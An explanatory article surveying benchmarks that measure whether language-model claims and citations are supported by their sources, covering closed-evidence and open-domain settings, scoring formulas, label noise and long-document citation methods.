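# Closed-evidence and open-domain benchmarks for checking whether language-model claims are supported by their sources

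## Claims, citations and the two sources of evidence

Chatbots and search assistants built on large language models often follow a statement with a link or footnote to a page that should support it. Users rarely open these pages (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Verified Misguidance*), so a bad citation can pass for a good one. Researchers therefore build benchmarks, sets of test cases with known answers, to measure how often the cited or retrieved evidence supports the text. Some benchmarks supply the documents to check against, while others make the checker search for them in a large stored collection or on the live web. Because of this difference, scores that look alike can mean quite different things.

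These benchmarks check individual claims. A claim is a statement, usually one sentence or less, that someone can check against evidence. A citation links a claim to a source.

### From Wikipedia facts to model-written text

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in the introductions of Wikipedia pages, then altered many of them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one name for another. A second round of annotators, who did not know which sentence a claim came from, labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences that justified their choice. The third label was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute. A system being tested receives only the claim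 and has to search Wikipedia for evidence before choosing a label. Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one of the sources worth consulting.

People wrote the claims in FEVER, but as language models became fluent, interest moved to checking what the models write. In early 2023, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four commercial search engines that answer in prose. Human judges found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) counted papers on generating text with references to evidence and found two from 2022, 16 from 2023 and 106 from 2024. Some of the systems in those papers retrieve sources first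 and write from them, while others write first and then look for a source, which gives a post-hoc citation.

### Support, truth and attribution

A text supports a claim if a reader who accepts the text would have to accept the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most widely used formal version of this idea, called "attributable to identified sources". The definition has two main conditions: the system must supply source passages P along with its sentence s, and a generic hearer must be willing to affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

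The sentence also has to make sense on its own before annotators apply the test. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and the system answers "he was 25 years old". Annotators judge the full meaning, which is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A passage with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release month supports that, even though it never gives his age, because the reader only needs to subtract. The standard is otherwise strict, and annotators must withhold the label if the sentence has misleading wording, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail.

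A cited source can be on the right topic and still not support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim because it defines them as infinite sums.

Suppose a model writes "Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12%" and cites the report of a clinical trial. In the trial, the 12% fall occurred only in patients over 65. A news story repeats the figure without the age limit. Years later, other researchers review the evidence on the drug and find no effect on admissions.

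The verdict depends on which of these texts the verifier reads. (A verifier is the model or person that compares a claim with evidence and gives a verdict.)

| Evidence | Verdict on "Drug D cut hospital admissions by 12%" |
|---|---|
| The cited trial report | Not fully supported: the claim has lost its age limit |
| The news story | Supported |
| The later review | Refuted |

Each of the three verdicts is correct for the text it was checked against. Attribution means linking a claim to a source that supports it, and the model failed at this because it cited the trial, which doesn't support the claim. Citing the news story would have made the attribution succeed without making the claim any truer. A claim is true if it is correct about the world, whatever its cited source contains. The review is probably the best of the three guides to whether this claim is true, though reviewers can be wrong.

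Errors like the one about Drug D are common. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the scientific texts behind them. Three of the ten models they tested, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, stated broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Seo and colleagues examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and judged that 30.6% distorted their source. The distortions they describe include lost qualifiers, but in most of the failures in their data, the claim was absent from the cited page.

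Support and truth tend to go together. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores the two separately on the same answers and finds that claims supported by a cited or retrieved page are more factual than those without support. But false claims can also have supporting sources. For *DREAM* (2026), researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and found a real web page that supports each false claim. A check that only compares each claim with its page will pass all 15 false claims.

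### Where the labels blur

Most benchmarks keep FEVER's three labels or something close to them, but these don't fit the Drug D claim well because the trial report supports only part of it. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026), a tool for checking the references in scientific manuscripts, adds a "partially supported" label for overstatements, missing nuances and shifts of scope, which would fit the claim. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a set of 4,568 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, adds a different fourth label for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. A verifier that read both the news story and the review would need this label.

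With fewer labels, the outcome depends on a rule that benchmark designers do not always state. *When Verification Fails* (2026) distinguishes two such rules. The first accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, and the second rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. Suppose the verifier sees only one sentence from the trial report, which gives the result for patients over 65. The first rule rejects the Drug D claim because the sentence does not cover younger patients, while the second accepts it because nothing in the sentence contradicts it.

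The label "not enough information" varies most in meaning between benchmarks. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it means the benchmark's own collection holds no evidence on the claim. In HealthFC, which covers everyday health questions, it means no clinical trial has settled the matter. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, dropped every claim with this label from their experiments, partly because the definitions did not match.

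### Five parts, four settings

Any benchmark of this kind has a claim, some evidence, a verifier, an answer key and a score. The answer key contains the correct verdicts and the gold evidence, which is the passages that annotators marked as settling each claim. The answer key can be incomplete. When Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of FEVER's claims, they found that the ordinary annotators had recorded only about 72% of the usable evidence.

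The settings differ first in the second part, the evidence. Four cases run from the most closed to the most open:

1. **Given passages.** The benchmark supplies a few sentences. If they include the trial's result for patients over 65, the verifier only has to notice the age limit.
2. **One long given document.** The benchmark supplies the whole trial report, and the age limit may sit in one row of one table. Mocan and colleagues' tool put a correct passage among its top three for 98% of the claims they tested against abstracts, but for only 68% of a different set that they tested against full papers.
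3. **The page the model cited.** The model under test has chosen the source, and the checker has to fetch it. The link may be dead, or may open a summary that lacks the detail.
4. **Free search.** The checker starts from the claim alone. It may come back with the trial, the news story, the review or none of them.

The first two are closed evidence because the benchmark supplies the documents the verifier uses to judge the claim. The fourth is open domain, so the verifier must find the evidence in a very large collection or on the web. The cited page falls in between because the verifier does not have to search for it, but the benchmark's designers did not choose it.

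FEVER's baseline system was much less accurate when it had to find its own evidence. When Thorne and colleagues gave its verifier the gold sentences, it labelled 80.8% of the development claims correctly. (Claims labelled "not enough information" have no gold sentences, so for those it got a sentence from a related page.) When the system had to find its own sentences, the same verifier got 52.1% right, or 32.6% if a "supported" or "refuted" verdict counted only with correct evidence. On the test claims, the last two figures were 50.9% and 31.9%. Newer work still finds a gap between retrieved and gold evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gained 14 to 22 points of accuracy by replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence.

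Papers use different names for these settings. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) uses "gold evidence" and "open book" for roughly the two ends of the list. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call Wikipedia a "closed source of evidence", in contrast to the open web. FEVER is still open domain in the sense above because its systems must search for evidence, though they search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia from June 2017.

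Closed evidence is also easy to confuse with "closed-book", which means nearly the opposite. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses "closed-book question answering" to describe a model that answers from memory, without any documents. A closed-book verifier would be given only the sentence about Drug D.

One model can be much better than another at one of these abilities and much worse at the other. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested the same models on writing answers that stick to a given document and on answering factual questions from memory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% with the document and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%.

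### Precision, recall and F1

The fifth part, the score, is often one of three numbers. Suppose the answer key marks four claims out of ten as supported. Verifier A passes five claims as supported, and three of those five are right. Its precision, the share of its passes that are correct, is 3/5 or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the supported claims that it passed, is 3/4 or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

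F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 7/10 here. A useless verifier can have high accuracy when most claims have the same label. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, which they filled with deliberate errors, the cited source supports the claim in only 18.4% of cases. A verifier that rejected every claim would have an accuracy of 81.6% and a recall of zero. Many researchers therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

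The same arithmetic scores a search, with passages in place of claims. FEVER's baseline retrieved evidence with a recall of 45.9% and a precision of 10.8%, for an F1 of 17.5%. (The citation precision and citation recall that Liu and colleagues report borrow the two words for somewhat different counts.)

F1 doesn't show whether a verifier tends to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. Verifier B passed only two of the same ten claims, both correctly, so its precision is 1.0, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67, the same as A's. But A passed two unsupported claims and B passed none. Leung and colleagues found the same problem with real models. The eight they tested were statistically indistinguishable on F1 for factual support but differed substantially in how readily they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. A developer who used the more lenient verifiers to train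 a citing model would be rewarding bad citations.

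## Building and scoring a benchmark with fixed evidence

A closed-evidence benchmark is a set of test cases, each with a claim, a document and a label for whether the document supports the claim. To build one, researchers have to find claims, pair each with a document, collect enough unsupported cases and have someone label them all.

### Making the test cases

FEVER's annotators wrote their own claims, but many newer benchmarks start from existing sentences. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses Wikipedia sentences with citations as claims and the cited web pages as evidence. A page often supports only part of a sentence, so GPT-3.5 split each sentence into smaller claims, three on average. Crowd workers then labelled each smaller claim "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported", with five workers on every test case. A sentence counts as supported only if all of its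 smaller claims are supported, and a mixture of labels counts as partial support.

Kamoi and colleagues took unsupported claims from Wikipedia instead of writing their own, since many of its sentences cite pages that don't fully support them. In the development set, the cited pages fully support 33.0% of the sentences, partially support 54.7% and do not support 12.3%. These figures almost certainly understate how well Wikipedia's citations support its text, because the researchers kept only 16.3% of the sentences they started with, and one of their filters removed every sentence that an older model classified as fully supported.

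Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, combined ten existing datasets, including WiCE, into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. The maintainers have since added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Models wrote most of the claims. The document used to check a claim is the original article or transcript if the claim comes from a summary, a retrieved passage if it comes from a search engine's answer, and a passage someone found afterwards if it comes from an answer written from memory. Tang, Laban and Durrett left out datasets with planted errors, so the unsupported claims are real mistakes by models or Wikipedia's editors. WiCE's labels came from crowd workers, although LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces the public ranking, credits all the benchmark's labels to expert annotators.

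*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) merges seven datasets of answers with evidence. Three of them are also in LLM-AggreFact, including the data from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines, so the two benchmarks are not independent. Some of the original datasets had three labels. Li and colleagues converted all the labels to "attributable" or "not attributable", then sampled the cases so that half have each label.

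Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, built their benchmark, CAQA, without annotators. They started from a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts, and from existing questions that the graph can answer. For each question, they pulled out the facts that lead to the answer and had ChatGPT write them up as a passage, which gives a supported case. The other labels come from editing the facts before ChatGPT writes the passage:

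- **Partially supported:** delete one of the facts. In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the passage only lists him in the cast.
- **Contradictory:** swap the answer for something else of the same type, such as another person.
- **Irrelevant:** use a different set of facts with a similar structure.

The edit determines the label, so Hu and colleagues could produce 161,100 cases cheaply.

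Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) tests responses that models write themselves, rather than ready-made claims. Each of its 860 public and 859 private examples pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a request written by a human rater, and the model under test has to answer from the document alone. For version 2, released in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues kept the examples but changed the judges. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, now judge whether the document supports everything in the response that needs support. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to answer the request. The final score averages the two judges' results.

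| Benchmark | Claims | Documents | Unsupported cases | Who or what sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | The cited web pages | Editors' real citation errors | Crowd workers (three labels) |
| LLM-AggreFact | Mostly model-written sentences | Articles, transcripts and passages | Real errors | Annotators of eleven earlier datasets (two labels) |
| AttributionBench | Claims from model-written answers | Passages, often short extracts from web pages | Half of all cases, by sampling | Annotators of seven earlier datasets (two labels) |
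| CAQA | Answers from a knowledge graph | Passages that ChatGPT wrote | Deleted or swapped facts | The edit (four labels) |
| FACTS Grounding v2 | Responses from the model under test | Documents from the web | That model's own errors | Two judge models (pass or fail) |

### How well verifiers do

The LLM-AggreFact ranking uses balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

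The maintainers calculate this for each of the eleven datasets and take the plain average. A verifier that accepts every claim scores only 50% on this measure, even on RAGTruth, the largest dataset, where 92% of the claims are supported.

In 2024, GPT-4 scored 75.3% on the original ten datasets. Tang, Laban and Durrett trained a much smaller verifier, also called MiniCheck, that scored 74.7%. Running the whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. A later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 77.4%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Without the reasoning, its score fell to 57.5%.

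As of 15 November 2026, the top system on the public ranking was Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, with 79.45%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a product their company sells, which combines the verdicts of three models.

That lead of 0.06 points means very little. One of the eleven datasets, AggreFact-CNN, contains summaries of news articles and has only 57 unsupported claims. Catching one more of them raises a system's overall average by about 0.08 points, which is more than the lead. Hobbs and Hinson put the 95% interval for their score at 78.47% to 80.53% and call the two systems statistically indistinguishable. GauntletScore's place at the top also depends on AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 76.45% and nimble-v4-max scores 67.6%. Nimble-v4-max leads by 0.8 points on the average of the other ten datasets.

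A checker with high balanced accuracy can still be wrong about most of the claims it rejects. GauntletScore has a balanced accuracy of 87.84% on RAGTruth, where it accepts 84.9% of the supported claims and rejects 90.8% of the unsupported ones. But supported claims outnumber unsupported ones there by about twelve to one, so roughly two-thirds of the claims it rejects are supported.

Verifiers' scores have barely improved on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to questions from specialists. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it in 2024, and the six best systems on the ranking in November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Models got much better over that period, so the lack of progress is probably due to problems with the labels or the supplied evidence.

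On FACTS Grounding, the best score in December 2025 was 74.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. These scores depend heavily on the two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which are not very accurate. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%, and both had a macro-F1 of about 65%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed on about 79%, but it would have caught no bad responses and had a macro-F1 of about 44%.

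Models also tend to favour their own writing, which is why Cheng and colleagues used two judges, one from Google and one from OpenAI. The four models with the highest scores come from the same two companies. Those models may simply be better, but the possible bias is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points.

### Scoring an answer with several citations

A model's answer usually has several sentences, each of which may cite more than one source. The standard way to score such answers comes from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen, Yu and Chen introduced in 2023 in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Let *s* be a sentence and *C* the set of passages it cites. Let V(P, s) be 1 if the verifier judges that the text P supports *s*, and 0 otherwise.

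Citation recall measures how many sentences have enough support:

- recall(s) = 1 if *C* is not empty and V(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise
- citation recall = the average of recall(s) over all sentences

Citation precision measures how many of the citations are useful. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence *s* alone (V(c, s) = 0) and the other citations in *C* together support it (V(C without c, s) = 1).

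- precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise
- citation precision = the average of precision(c) over all citations

Suppose a model writes three sentences about Drug D, with four citations:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 4,000 patients and lasted two years. | A gives the number of patients, B gives the length | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
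| Among patients over 65, hospital admissions fell by 12%. | C reports this result, D only describes the disease | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
| Doctors in ten countries now prescribe the drug. | None | 0 | – |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 3/4, or 0.75. A and B fully support the first sentence only when combined, so both count as useful. D is irrelevant because C supports the second sentence without it. The third sentence has no citations, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

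These formulas give no credit for partial support. If the model had left out B, the first sentence would have a recall of 0. A's precision would also fall to 0, even though A correctly gives the number of patients. Citation recall would drop to 1/3. Citation precision would also drop to 1/3, since only C would be useful among the three remaining citations.

V is itself a model, so its mistakes affect both scores. ALCE used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter verifier. When Li and colleagues tested TRUE on AttributionBench, its macro-F1 averaged 72.2% on four of the datasets and 80.5% on the other three. A model could also get full marks by copying a passage and citing it, even if it didn't answer the question. ALCE therefore scores correctness and fluency separately.

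### What fixing the evidence buys

When every verifier reads the same text, a wrong verdict has to come from the verifier or from the label. Mocan and colleagues tested several models on 100 claims from scientific papers, first with the passages that annotators had marked and then with the three passages that their own search ranked highest. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its medium reasoning setting, got 73% of the verdicts right with the annotators' passages and 64% with the search results. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model, fell from 64% to 47%. The open model was 9 points behind with the annotators' passages and 17 points behind with the search results, so the results with search alone would overstate the gap between the models when both have the right passages.

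Fixed cases also let researchers compare two verifiers claim by claim, which makes small differences easier to detect. This let Hobbs and Hinson show that GauntletScore beats one of its three component models by 1.66 points, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 2.53. They could also trace each of the 29,320 verdicts to the step that decided it, to see which of their rules did more harm than good on the raw counts. One rule, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document, caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

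### What the supplied document hides

This control also leaves searching out of the test, because someone has already found the evidence. Kamoi and colleagues note that the cited pages in WiCE are about the same people and events as the claims, so a verifier rarely has to work out whether a page describes the right fresco, as it would with pages from a search engine. Tang, Laban and Durrett also assume that one document is enough to support each supported claim, and they found no need to combine documents in any of their datasets. A verifier can therefore do well on these benchmarks without being able to find evidence or combine it from several sources.

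Kamoi and colleagues also believe that many of the unsupported claims in WiCE are true and simply have the wrong page attached.

Sometimes the evidence given to the model contains less than the annotators saw. Li and colleagues studied more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5 on AttributionBench and traced about 26.8% of them to this problem. The annotators had read whole web pages, but the model received only the extracts they copied out. If the deciding sentence was elsewhere on the page, a verifier was marked wrong for correctly judging that the extracts didn't support the claim. This may partly explain the poor scores on ExpertQA, which is also in AttributionBench. No model Li and colleagues tested scored above 62% on it, even after training on similar examples.

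### Negatives that are too easy

When a program or a model creates a benchmark's unsupported cases, they can contain patterns that real errors lack. Mocan and colleagues got an F1 of 80% with their tool on SCitance, a dataset in which a language model wrote the false claims. They think this score is inflated because the false claims often contain an obvious negation, which a verifier can detect without comparing the claim with the evidence. The tool got 62% on Citation-Integrity, which has real citation errors such as oversimplified findings.

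CAQA may have a similar problem. Without training, all the verifiers that Hu and colleagues tested struggled to tell its unsupported labels apart. After training on CAQA's own examples, most of the language models scored above 90% on every label. GPT-3.5 averaged about 80% on AttributionBench after training, even though it had only two labels to choose from. The datasets differ in many ways, but one plausible explanation for the higher scores on CAQA is that the models learned to recognise its edits. However, Hu and colleagues also found that models trained on CAQA beat existing specialised verifiers on data from elsewhere, so the models do learn something general from the examples. A score of 90% on CAQA is still weak evidence of how well a model checks real citations.

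Automatic edits can also produce doubtful labels. In one of the paper's examples of a contradiction, the answer is that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*. According to the cited passage, Arnold Leibovit directed the 1987 film *The Puppetoon Movie*. A reader could reasonably take these to be two different works, in which case the passage doesn't contradict the answer.

To train MiniCheck, Tang, Laban and Durrett made harder artificial negatives. They break a claim into individual facts and have GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the fact that a trial lasted two years, these could be "The trial began in March 2019" and "The trial ended in March 2021". GPT-4 then writes one document from all the sentences, which supports the claim, and another with one sentence missing, which does not. Since the same claim appears with both labels,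 the verifier can't infer the label from the claim's wording and has to use the document.

### Partial support with only two labels

Most sentences in WiCE are partially supported, but LLM-AggreFact has no label for partial support and counts them as unsupported. As a result, it labels 247 of WiCE's 358 test sentences unsupported. The Drug D claim, which only lacks its age limit, would get the same label as a made-up claim.

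Mocan and colleagues measured how much the rule for scoring partial support matters. The datasets they tested their tool on have no label for partial support, so they scored the same verdicts under two rules. The lenient rule counts partial support as support, and the strict rule counts it as not enough information.

| Dataset | Accuracy, lenient rule | Accuracy, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 91% | 65% |
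| SCitance | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal | 66% | 39% |

On Citation-Integrity, the rule for handling partial support changes the score by 40 points, whereas the best and worst models tested on that dataset differ by only 14. A published accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also state how they handled partial support.

### Ambiguous labels and model rankings

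Some labels are wrong, and some claims have no clearly right label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this affects comparisons between verifiers. (*Verified Misguidance* is a separate study whose first author is also called Seo.) Seo, Han and colleagues used 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks: the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact plus SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. About half of the claims were labelled "supported".

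Reading every claim closely would have taken too long, so the researchers used models to find claims with questionable labels. Four models gave verdicts with reasons. Where a verdict differed from the human label, three model judges checked whether the reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful. This left 344 claims on which a model had disagreed with the label and its reasoning had passed this check. Two of the researchers then read each claim and decided that the label was wrong for 117, that 159 were ambiguous, and that the model was wrong about the remaining 68, or about a fifth.

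Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the full sample and ambiguous claims 9.1%. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In others, it depends on whether a rounded number still counts as a match. Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims and ranked nine verifiers again. Some of the macro-F1 scores were:

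| Verifier | Original sample | Cleaned sample | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the cleaned sample, at 88.7, with nine worked examples in its prompt.

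The method probably exaggerates MiniCheck's fall. A label could change only if a large general-purpose model had disagreed with it, so the corrections mostly bring the labels closer to such models' judgments. Seo and colleagues left the four models that flagged the claims out of the ranking, but o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may well interpret ambiguous sentences in a similar way. o1 scored 9.4 on the ambiguous claims, far worse than guessing, partly because those claims were included only after a similar model had rejected their labels. Still, the researchers read all 344 claims themselves, and the 117 wrong labels they found are enough to change a ranking in which second and third place were 0.7 points apart.

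Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had balanced the labels and an earlier filter had removed about 42% of the claims as too vague to check. They also did not read the claims on which the models agreed with the label, so they would have missed any errors there.

The errors varied by dataset. Cleaning reduced the number of AggreFact-CNN claims labelled unsupported from 47 to 21, the steepest drop of any dataset. This dataset also puts GauntletScore ahead of nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 claims labelled unsupported in the full set, but if those labels are as unreliable as the ones in the sample, many of the 57 may be supported or ambiguous.

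Bad labels can't explain every conflict between studies, however. *ThinknCheck* reports that MiniCheck 7B has a balanced accuracy of 50.0% on SciFact, no better than chance. Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 89.8 for the same verifier on their SciFact claims. Their sample was small, but they found only one ambiguous claim among the 90 they took from SciFact, so cleaning the labels is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two teams may have differed in how they prepared the documents or converted SciFact's three labels into two.

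## Long documents: reading the whole text or searching within it

Suppose a user gives a model the full 40-page trial report on Drug D and asks whether the drug cuts hospital admissions. Early language models could take in fewer than 2,000 tokens at once, or about three pages, so a search program had to pick out a few passages for them. Many current models can read the whole report, which makes searching within it optional.

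If a benchmark makes every system search before it answers, a bad citation can have two causes. The search may have missed the relevant passage, or the model may have received it and cited something else. The score doesn't distinguish between them. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) made this argument in *Attribute or Abstain*, which introduced LAB, a benchmark for citing evidence from long documents. Earlier comparisons of citation methods had used collections like Wikipedia, which no model could read in full, so the results depended on how good the search was. In LAB, the model gets one document that fits in its context window, the amount of text it can read at once.

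### Five ways to cite one document

LAB combines six existing datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average document |
|---|---|---|
| QASPER | Answer questions about research papers | 3,937 words |
| Natural Questions | Answer questions from a Wikipedia page | 4,693 words |
| Evidence Inference | Classify the results of clinical trials | 3,962 words |
| WiCE | Check Wikipedia sentences against the pages they cite | 1,339 words |
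| ContractNLI | Check statements against contracts | 1,697 words |
| GovReport | Summarise US government reports | 8,464 words |

Buchmann and colleagues compared five ways of producing an answer with evidence:

- **Direct citation:** the model reads the whole document and writes its answer and citations in one step.
- **Post hoc:** the model reads the whole document and answers, then a search program looks for passages that match the answer.
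- **Retrieve first:** a search program picks passages that match the question, and the model sees only those.
- **Reduced direct citation** and **reduced post hoc:** a search program first cuts the document to ten segments, and the model then works as in the first or second method.

They scored the evidence in two ways. Three of the datasets have a fixed set of possible answers, such as "supported" and "not supported". For these, they compared the cited passages with the gold evidence and calculated F1. For the other three, they used a verifier. If an answer has *n* statements, and the model cites evidence Eᵢ for statement rᵢ, then

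attributability = (1/n) × Σ M(Eᵢ, rᵢ)

where M is the verifier's verdict, 1 for support and 0 otherwise. This is essentially the citation recall from ALCE. The researchers chose the verifier for each dataset by testing three candidates on 200 human-labelled cases. They picked MiniCheck for QASPER and TRUE for the other two, with balanced accuracies between 78% and 83%.

The average evidence scores over all six datasets were:

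| Model | Direct | Post hoc | Retrieve first | Reduced direct | Reduced post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 57.0 | 45.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on the tasks | 68.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 67.5 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 32.0 | 47.2 |
| Longchat 7B | 10.5 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 17.2 | 39.2 |

GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL did best when they cited directly from the full text, and GPT-3.5 did best when it cited directly from the ten segments. The two small models without task training did much better when a program found their evidence after they had answered. Longchat's answers scored about the same either way, averaging 31.5 with direct citation and 32.5 with post hoc citation, so its problem was producing citations. Flan-T5-XL is also a small model, but training on the tasks put it ahead of GPT-4.

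On some datasets, the scoring method limits how well the search program can score. Most cases in Evidence Inference have only one gold paragraph, but the program always returned two in the post-hoc and retrieve-first methods, so its F1 in those cases could not exceed 0.67 even when one paragraph was correct, because precision was 0.5. This explains part, but not most, of GPT-4's low post-hoc score on this dataset, since GPT-4 scored 24 post hoc and 64 when citing directly.

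GovReport was an exception. All five models got their best evidence scores there with one of the two post-hoc methods, probably because summaries reuse the report's wording, which a program can easily match. Whether reading or searching works better therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers ran each experiment only once and tested GPT-4 on 100 cases per dataset, so a gap of a few points for GPT-4 is weak evidence of a real difference.

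### Better support for worse answers

On QASPER, the method with the best evidence scores gave most models worse answers:

| Model | Support, retrieve first | Support, direct | Answer quality, retrieve first | Answer quality, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 | 55 | 42 | 51 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 74 | 57 | 43 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 39 | 27 | 35 |
| Longchat 7B | 56 | 6 | 29 | 21 |

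A model that sees only two paragraphs will tend to write something they support, but they may be the wrong paragraphs or contain only part of the answer. If the search returns the result for patients over 65 from one site of the Drug D trial, the model can report and cite that result accurately and still give the wrong answer for the trial as a whole.

GPT-4's F1 for recognising questions that the paper doesn't answer also fell, from 71 with direct citation to 56 when it retrieved first. Two paragraphs can't show that the answer is missing from the rest of the paper. Buchmann and colleagues leave refusals out of the attributability score because a refusal needs no evidence. Wrongly refusing a question therefore doesn't lower that score, so they report the F1 for unanswerable questions separately.

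A developer who looked only at support would choose to retrieve first for all five models, and four of them would give worse answers as a result. GPT-4's figures are uncertain because its sample is small, but GPT-3.5 shows the same trade-off on QASPER's full test set of 1,451 questions.

Correct answers with too little cited evidence are also common. The researchers read the 50 GPT-3.5 responses on QASPER with the lowest support scores. Many of the answers were correct, but 46 of the 50 responses did not cite enough evidence. QASPER answers often combine several facts, and the model tended to cite passages for only some of them. Discarding answers with weak citations would have removed many good answers on QASPER, although it worked well on Natural Questions, where most answers are a single fact.

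### Longer inputs

LAB's documents are short by current standards. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 on inputs of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. It scored citations with ALCE's formulas and a verifier built for long texts.

Models with similar answer scores often had very different citation scores. On questions about a single document, answers from the open model Qwen2-57B had a recall of 61.7%, not far behind GPT-4o's 70.4%, but its citation F1 was 3.8%, against 33.5% for GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues suspect that open models often answer from memory and ignore the text. A low citation score is consistent with that, but also with a model using the text and citing it badly, which LAB's results for Longchat suggest can happen.

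To isolate the effect of length, the researchers kept the questions the same and added more irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the citation F1 of Llama 3.1 8B fell by about 10 points as the text grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The score of Llama 3.1 70B fell less, and GPT-4o's barely changed.

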